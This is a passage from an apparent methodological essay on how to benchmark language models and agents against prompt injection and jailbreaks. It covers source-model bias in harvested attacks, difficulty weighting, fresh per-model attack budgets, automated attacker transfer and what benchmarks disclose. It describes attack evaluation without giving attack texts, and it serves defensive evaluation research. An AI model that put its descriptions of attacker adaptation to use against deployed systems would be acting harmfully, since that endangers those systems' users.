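Here $v_m$ is the model's general vulnerability, $e_a$ is the attack's general strength, and $I_{am}$ is 1 if $m$ is the attack's source and 0 otherwise. The number $g$ measures the source's extra vulnerability to attacks harvested from it. For A and B in the matrix above, the average rates imply that running an attack on its source multiplies the odds of success by nearly six.

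This method accounts for differences in the strength of the attacks each model faces, which leaving out a model's own attacks does not. It needs results for the same attacks on many models, including the source models, but little extra computing. The simple version assumes that every source has the same extra vulnerability. Builders can instead use a different term for each pair of source and target, which would also capture similarities between related models. They would then need further assumptions to separate a model's general vulnerability from its response to particular sources. No version can reveal weaknesses that the harvest missed entirely.

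No injection benchmark seems to have published a model with such a source term. Chang and colleagues came close for jailbreaks by subtracting the general strength of each template and the difficulty of each request. In the nearest example for agents, *OpenART Arena*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) attacked 75 combinations of 15 agents and five language models. Differences between the language models accounted for 73.6% of the variation in attack success rates, and differences between the agents for 25.2%. About three quarters of the variation between the agents' average rates comes from one agent, Aider, which also completed the fewest ordinary tasks.

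A simpler approach is to group the test items by difficulty and report a model's results for each group. *Adversarial Benchmark Evaluation Rectified by Controlling for Difficulty* calls these results a characteristic curve. It estimates the score on the original test by weighting each group's result by the group's share of that test. In one of its image-recognition experiments, a network scored 69.1% on a test with extra hard images and 76.7% on the original test. Weighting the results from the harder test gave an estimate of 76.4%.

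This works only if selection changes the number of easy and hard items but not which items make up each difficulty level. When the researchers also balanced image types among the hard examples, one estimate was 78.8%, compared with a measured score of 75.0%. They also warn that the difficulty ratings must come from models that predate the adversarial selection.

Harvesting injections usually violates the first condition. In the first hand-counted case, 30 attacks break only A and 30 break only B. Both groups might be equally hard for other models to resist, but the set harvested with A includes all of the first group and none of the second. Weighting by difficulty cannot restore the missing attacks. The curves could still help correct for the low share of easy attacks in a harvested set if the builders have a sample of the original pool and can estimate the pool's share from it.

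### Attacking every model afresh

Testers can avoid relying on one source model by attacking every model separately with the same budget and counting all the attempts, roughly as in the Arena's live competition. Attackers can then adapt to each model, and luck and filtering don't bias the results because nobody selects attacks for a later comparison.

The budget has to specify how many attempts the attacker gets and how they are arranged. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested eight attack methods on three open-weight models and found that changing the number and arrangement of attempts reversed the ranking of two methods. Results also depended on how success was defined. Attacks in languages with little training data had an average success rate of 96.0% when the researchers looked for keywords in the response, but 2.7% when a language model judged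 it. The study ranked attack methods, but the ranking of models could also reverse if one resists most first attempts and another is better at resisting repeated attempts.

Running a fresh attack on each model also takes many attempts when the models are robust. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 0.5% and 0.25%, testers would need about 9,400 attempts on each model if every attempt were independent, and more if a few people made most of the attempts. They have to start again whenever a vendor releases a new model.

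Giving each model the same number of attack attempts doesn't make the attacks equally suited to each model, because attackers bring habits from models they have attacked before. An automated attacker can have a stronger bias of this kind. *Climbing the Hill* (Yin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) trained an attacker model against GPT-5.6 Terra and tested it on six other models. It succeeded within ten attempts in 21.8% to 95.4% of test cases, depending on the model. The results don't show how much of this difference comes from the models' robustness and how much from their similarity to GPT-5.6 Terra. Testers could reduce the problem by using several attackers with different training histories and reporting the results for each attacker separately.

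Chen and colleagues used one automated attacker that received feedback from each of their 75 combinations. However, the attacker had more options against some agents than others, because each agent exposed only the parts of its environment that its software supported. GLM-5.2, one of the five models under test, also had to confirm each success. If it makes different errors on its own responses than on those of other models, the comparison will be biased even though every combination faced new attacks.

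Repeated competitions, such as the six Arena rounds that Reflection lists, keep the attacks current. Scores from different rounds aren't directly comparable, because the scenarios change and the attackers gain experience. Organisers could include the same reference model in every round and compare new models with it. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) uses a reference system to set its grades. However, a reference can introduce its own bias if attackers have already learned its weaknesses.

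### What a benchmark should disclose

Builders may have good reasons to withhold attack texts, but they can still publish enough information for readers to judge a comparison:

- The version of every source model, with the number of attackers, attempts and successes for each.
- The rules for selecting attacks, how many attacks each rule removed, and whether the organisers kept the failures.
- The number of runs before selection, and whether the final scores come from new runs.
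- The number of successes and runs for every pair of source and target model, including reruns on the source.
- Which developers received the attacks, and which tested models are related to a source model.
- The definition of success and the judge's error rate on each model.
- For fresh attacks, the budget per model and the models on which any automated attacker trained or practised.
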